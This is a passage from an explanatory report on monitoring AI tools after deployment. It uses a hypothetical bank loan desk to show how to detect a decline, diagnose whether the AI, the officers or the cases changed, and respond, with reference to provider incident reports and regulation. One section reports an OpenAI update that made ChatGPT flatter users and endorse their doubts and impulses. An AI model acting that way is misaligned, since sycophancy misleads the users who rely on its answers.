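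Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, study the same problem in a hospital, using the example of an algorithm that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. Doctors are more likely to give high-risk patients a follow-up appointment. These appointments prevent some readmissions, so many correct warnings look like false alarms, while the algorithm's low-risk predictions look more accurate than they are.

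They compare three criteria for raising an alarm:

| Criterion | Alarm if | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Predictions of return, or of no return, are right less often than a set minimum | Can miss a decline in a small group |
| Accuracy by group | The same happens within any group chosen in advance | Needs more data at the start, and several tests at once |
| Overconfidence | Predicted risks are more extreme than the true risks, by more than a set tolerance, for any kind of patient | Harder to explain to users |

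Each criterion can use ordinary records, in which doctors decide who gets an appointment, or data from a trial that assigns appointments at random with known probabilities. With ordinary records, all three criteria require that no unrecorded factor affects both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. The first two also require that every patient has some chance of either treatment, and the hospital must first spend time learning how its doctors choose.

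In the simulations, the risk of return changed suddenly by 10 or 20 percentage points for all or some patients. Among the charts that corrected for the doctors' actions, those that checked for overconfidence were consistently the best at detecting the change. Their lead tended to be greater when the change was small or affected fewer patients. A chart without any correction was the fastest when everyone's risk changed, partly because the apparent accuracy of the algorithm's warnings had already dropped when doctors began to use it. In other cases the chart was among the slowest.

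Random assignment sped up detection when the change affected patients with an appointment, but slowed it down when the change affected those without one, because ordinary practice already provided more data on the second group. It made little difference for the overconfidence criterion. Feng and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable for this hospital to use that criterion with ordinary records, although they would want to simulate more situations first. The loan desk could apply the criterion to the chances of default that officers record, as long as it corrects for any calls.

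Their earlier paper examines the simpler approach of monitoring only the patients who received no extra treatment. Feng and colleagues show that this can work if the chart tracks how outcomes relate to predictions, and if any bias in who goes untreated stays the same over time. But if doctors treat nearly everyone the algorithm marks as high-risk, few of those patients remain to monitor. In a simulation where the algorithm went wrong mainly on high-risk patients, greater trust in it substantially delayed the alarm. The problem is worse for a loan desk that always refuses the businesses its AI flags, because it never observes loan outcomes for any of them.

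The same paper includes a test on real records from a San Francisco hospital. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict nausea after surgery, stopped updating it, and monitored it from December 2019. The chart began to climb in May 2020 and raised an alarm late that year. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. A second version, retrained after every ten patients and monitored from October 2020, raised no alarm. In simulations, retraining delayed alarms after large changes and often prevented them after small ones, because the algorithm adapted before enough evidence had built up. That is a good outcome if the updates restore the algorithm's accuracy. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, lists monitoring with ordinary records as an alternative when a hospital would struggle to keep a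 group of patients outside an algorithm's influence.

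## Finding the cause and responding

An alarm shows only that graders have marked more decisions unsound than the bank expected. Suppose the loan desk's CUSUM chart raises an alarm in the ninth quarter, when the graders mark 14% of decisions unsound, up from 10% in the baseline year. The increase could be due to chance, stricter graders, harder applications, a worse AI or less careful officers. These causes need very different responses, so the bank should find the cause before it makes any lasting change.

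| Explanation | Test | Result if it is the whole cause | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Grade a fresh sample of recent decisions | About 10% unsound | 14% |
| Changed graders | Grade anchor cases in the same batch | About 14% of anchor cases unsound | 10% |
| Harder cases | Apply the baseline formula for expected errors | About 14% expected | 11% |
| Changed AI | Run the old and current versions on the same files | The current version errs more, and officers catch as many planted errors as before | 20% against 18% |
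| Changed people | Compare catch rates on equally hard planted cases | Officers catch fewer, and the two versions err equally often | 40%, down from 50% |

Here the last three explanations are all partly right. That is probably common, so the bank should run all five tests even if an early one finds something.

### Chance and stricter graders

The audits that triggered the alarm can't also confirm it, because bad luck alone can trigger an alarm. The bank instead draws 700 of the quarter's 1,700 unaudited decisions. If nothing had changed, about 70 of them would be unsound. The graders find 98, which is 2.8 standard errors above the expected number, allowing for uncertainty in the baseline rate.

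Had they found 72, the bank would have treated the alarm as false, restarted the chart at zero and left the limit alone.

The graders also read 500 anchor cases in the same batch and still mark 10% of them unsound, so they don't seem to have become stricter. The unsound rate is 4 points higher for new decisions than for anchor cases, with a standard error of 1.9 points, so decisions have probably got worse, though the size of the decline is uncertain. Grading both samples takes 400 hours at 20 minutes a file, which is a good reason to set the chart's limit high.

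### Harder cases or a different AI

The baseline formula from the risk-adjusted chart predicts 77 errors in the 700 recent files, or 11%, so harder applications explain about one of the four extra percentage points. But the formula uses only recorded facts, so it would miss an unrecorded change, such as messier accounts.

Rerunning stored files provides a second check and tests the AI as well. The bank runs the old and current versions on files from the baseline year and from the latest quarter, and graders determine how often each version's recommendation is wrong:

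| | Baseline files | Recent files |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 16% | 18% |
| Current version | 18% | 20% |

The files have become harder, because both versions err more often on the recent ones. The AI has also become worse, because the current version errs more often than the old one on either set of files. As with blind second decisions, graders only need to read the files on which the versions disagree. If the versions disagree on 60 of 1,000 recent files, and the current version is wrong on 40 of those and the old one on the other 20, the current version's error rate is 2 percentage points higher, or 2.6 standard errors.

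An AI can also give different answers to the same question even when its version hasn't changed. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites an older study in which GPT-4 chose a different answer 25.5% of the time when radiology exam questions were repeated after several months. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the change was random or whether the new answers were worse. The bank should therefore run each version twice on the same day to see how often its answers differ.

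### When the provider has retired the old version

If the bank can no longer run the old version, it can still compare the two versions on the baseline files, because the decision log contains the old version's answers to them. It can run the current version on those files and compare 18% with 16%. It can't find out how the old version would have done on recent files.

Reruns can make a newer AI look better than it is if its training data include what happened next. That is unlikely for a bakery's decisions, but the current version's training data may well include the outcome of a merger from three years ago. The strategy unit should rerun only questions whose answers are still unknown or little reported.

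If the provider gives notice, the bank can run both versions on new files for a quarter before it switches. It shouldn't rely on a long chain of such comparisons, though, because each one has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and after four replacements the combined standard error would be about 1.5 points. Comparing every new version with the original saved answers avoids this buildup.

The bank could also keep an open-weight model, which it can download and run on its own machines, as a permanent basis for comparison. The model needn't be very good, and officers never see its answers. If its error rate rises from 25% on baseline files to 27% on recent ones, the files have probably become harder.

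### Changed people

In the fresh sample, the graders find that the AI was wrong in 140 of the 700 cases and that officers corrected 56 of those errors, or 40%. In the baseline year, officers corrected half. They may be checking less, or the new version's errors may be harder to spot. The bank can tell these explanations apart using planted cases, whose difficulty stays fixed. Officers caught 100 of 200 planted errors in the baseline year and 80 of 200 in the past year, a fall of about two standard errors, which suggests that they are checking less. If they had still caught half, the bank should have attributed the lower correction rate to the AI's errors becoming harder to spot.

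The bank can now account for the whole rise. Throughout, officers also make 2% of all decisions unsound by overturning correct advice.

| | AI errs | Officers catch | Errors missed | Unsound decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline year | 16% | 50% | 8% | 10% |
| With harder cases | 18% | 50% | 9% | 11% |
| And the current AI version | 20% | 50% | 10% | 12% |
| And officers' current checking | 20% | 40% | 12% | 14% |

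The split depends a little on which change the bank counts first. If it had started with the officers, their change would account for 1.6 points instead of 2, because failing to catch errors matters more when the AI makes more errors.

A bank with many branches can check this account in another way if it has run the stepped double wedge. It can then use Wang and Baiocchi's split of a changed global effect into the change in the immediate effect plus the habituation effect. Suppose similar groups of officers make the following shares of unsound decisions:

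| | Baseline year | Ninth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Never used the AI | 14% | 15% |
| Using it for the first time | 10% | 12% |
| Used it throughout | – | 14% |

The AI's immediate benefit has fallen from 4 points to 3, and habituation takes away another 2. The global benefit has therefore fallen from 4 points to 1:

1 − 4 = (3 − 4) + (−2).

The overall rate of unsound decisions rose by 4 points rather than 3 because harder applications added a point both with and without the AI.

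A lower immediate effect doesn't prove that the AI is worse. Wang and Baiocchi point out that the effect can also change as people gain experience, or when a shortage of resources forces certain decisions, as when a bank caps its lending. The reruns are better evidence of whether the AI has got worse. A negative habituation effect doesn't show what the habit is. Officers may have come to follow the AI too readily, or they may have grown tired of it and started to ignore good advice. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing people to find out. Planted cases with correct advice would also help, since officers who ignore the AI would reject more of that advice.

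### How providers have missed declines in their own products

The version number in the bank's log may stay the same while the AI gets worse. The software developer Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic has stressed that it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number. But a faulty upgrade to the software that runs the model lowered the quality of some Opus 4.1 answers for 56.5 hours in August 2025.

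Providers have published unusually frank accounts of several such declines. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in its Claude models in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its programming assistant in spring 2026.

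| Change | Began | Correction | Checks that missed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT update trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | 24 April 2025 | Rollback from 28 April | Standard tests, trial with a small group of users |
| Some Claude requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Fix from 4 September | Benchmarks, spot checks, release to a small group first |
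| Claude Code used less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Internal tests, which found only a slight loss |
| A bug kept deleting Claude Code's earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, staff use |
| An instruction made Claude Code write less | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Several weeks of internal tests |

Anthropic explained the change in default reasoning to users in the product. OpenAI did not proactively announce its update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

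The tests mostly failed because they didn't cover what had changed. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and the users in its trial liked the new version, though some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off. The reasoning bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for Anthropic's staff to reproduce. The instruction to write less passed the original tests, but one test in a broader set that Anthropic ran later showed a 3% drop.

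A decline can affect some customers much more than others. The server fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, rising to 16% in the worst hour, but a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Anthropic's tests didn't pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident log, lists the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault.

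A bank can test the AI on its own stored files every night, but if 0.8% of requests are affected, a run of 200 files would include only one or two of them. The bank also has to run the test through the same software its officers use. The 2026 changes to Claude Code didn't affect Anthropic's API, the direct connection that other companies' programs use, so a customer who reran old tasks through the API would have found nothing wrong.

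User complaints helped to reveal all of these problems, so the bank should give officers an easy way to report odd analyses, with the file number and time attached. It shouldn't treat the reports as proof, because complaints of declining quality often turn out to be unfounded, as Willison remarks. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how an OpenAI team investigating the company's programming assistant, Codex, spent a week testing hypotheses. The team reran tests on successive versions of the software, compared types of hardware, and reviewed more than 100 changes to one component. They found slightly worse performance on some older hardware and a bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, but no single large cause.

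The decline was partly due to a change in how people used Codex. More sessions had grown so long that the software had to summarise them, sometimes repeatedly, and performance fell with each summary. The company's main product figures had shown no decline. Officers at the loan desk could cause a similar problem if they started pasting ten years of accounts into the AI instead of three, and rerunning old files would not reveal it.

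Customers can sometimes gather evidence themselves. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, a customer, Stella Laurenzo, used records of 6,852 sessions to argue on 2 April 2026 that Claude Code had got worse. She dated the decline to February, but the first change Anthropic lists was on 4 March. Her records may have captured something other than the listed changes, or she may have got the date wrong. Disputes like this are a good reason for providers to publish dated changes.

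These declines lasted days or weeks, while drift takes years. The closest documented case of slow change is the spread of goblin mentions in OpenAI's models, which rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. A reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured such metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and training then spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that mentions dropped after the company retired the personality in March 2026 but rose again with GPT-5.5, whose training data contained many examples. Once someone notices the goblins, a word search can count them. A growing tendency to describe sound businesses as fragile could spread between versions in the same way, but a word search would not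 find it.

### Matching the response to the cause

If the files have become harder, the desk needs more time or more senior officers for the difficult ones. If the graders have changed, it needs to retrain the graders and correct the figures, and the loan officers should carry on as before.

In the worked example, the bank can act on both the AI and the officers. Going back to the old version of the AI would lower the share of unsound decisions from 14% to 12.8%. Getting officers to catch half the AI's errors again would lower it to 12%, and doing both would lower it to 11%. The rest of the rise comes from the harder files.

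Repairing the AI may be as simple as changing a setting. Claude Code's users could have restored the higher level of reasoning themselves, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. If no setting helps and the old version is gone, the bank may have to replace the tool. In the meantime, the bank can limit where officers use it. For example, if the AI is now wrong about 40% of restaurants and officers do better on restaurants without it, the bank could hide the analysis for those files and keep it for the rest.

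The right remedy for the officers depends on whether they can still judge a file alone. If their scores in unassisted exercises have held up, the bank should change the review step, for instance by asking for a first judgment on more files or allowing more time for each. If unassisted scores have fallen too, officers need practice without the AI. An officer who decided one file in ten alone would get about 50 practice files a quarter. There is little evidence on how much practice would restore lost judgment, so the bank should keep testing officers to see whether the practice works.

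Almost any response will appear to succeed. The results that set off the alarm are likely to reflect bad luck as well as bad decisions, so the next quarter's results will probably look better even if the bank does nothing. Where possible, the bank should therefore introduce the change in a randomly chosen half of its branches first and compare them with the others.

### Deciding in advance

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose two separate tests for medical AI. One asks whether the patients or data have changed. The other asks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ, which the hospital chooses according to what would matter clinically. If M is performance, the hospital acts when it can reject

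M(before) − M(now) ≤ τ.

At the loan desk, the measured fall is 4 points with a standard error of 1.9. That is 2.1 standard errors from zero, but only 1.1 above the bank's tolerance of 2 points. The bank can therefore be fairly confident that decisions have got worse, but it can't show that they have got worse by more than it tolerates. After an alarm, managers will favor whichever test supports their existing opinion of the AI, so the bank should write down beforehand which test applies to which action. Weak evidence is enough for a small step that the bank can easily undo, such as hiding the AI's recommendation on one type of file for a month, but replacing the tool should require stronger evidence.

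OpenAI had no such rule when it was deciding whether to release its April 2025 update. A few testers were uneasy about the update, but test results were good and users approved of it, so OpenAI released it. It has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the measurements look good.

The plan also needs a named owner outside the loan desk, who can limit the AI's use without the consent of whoever bought it. That person should keep one dated list of every change to the AI, its settings, the staff, the lending policy and the grading guide. When complaints about Claude rose sharply on 29 August 2025, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with a routine change it had made to its servers that day.

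### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act places duties on both the provider of a high-risk system and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Providers must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and report serious incidents. Deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, tell the provider about risks, keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, so a bank should check which date is now in force.

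The Act's credit category covers AI that assesses the creditworthiness of natural persons. Natural persons would include a baker who trades under her own name but generally not a limited company, so the duties may apply to only some of the loan desk's files. Most of the strategy unit's work falls outside the high-risk categories.

The Act addresses the person as well as the model. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and can disregard their output. Such a design permits good oversight but doesn't guarantee it, and the Act doesn't require anyone to measure whether the final decisions are getting worse.

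In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk for American banks. Supervisors can revise it without new legislation, so a bank should work from the current text. Under the 2011 version, banks should monitor models continually and compare their output with actual outcomes. The guidance defines a model by its quantitative output, a definition that fits the AI's 14% chance of default better than the prose around it and hardly fits a draft strategy assessment. Banks should also track how often staff override a model and how those overrides turn out. The guidance treats frequent or successful overrides as a sign that the model needs work, though at the loan desk the greater danger is that officers override the AI too rarely.

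In medicine, Dolin and colleagues note that US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidelines emphasise statistically valid monitoring of how software performs in real use. Practice is far behind these guidelines. They cite a review that found a post-release surveillance plan for only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools, and they describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices, and some of its questions concerned how clinicians interact with them. The request imposes no duties, but those questions address the joint decision of clinician and AI more closely than most rules do.

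The tests that Dolin and colleagues propose also measure the model alone. At the loan desk, they could detect the rise in the AI's error rate from 16% to 20%, but not the fall in the share of errors that officers catch, which added just as many unsound decisions.
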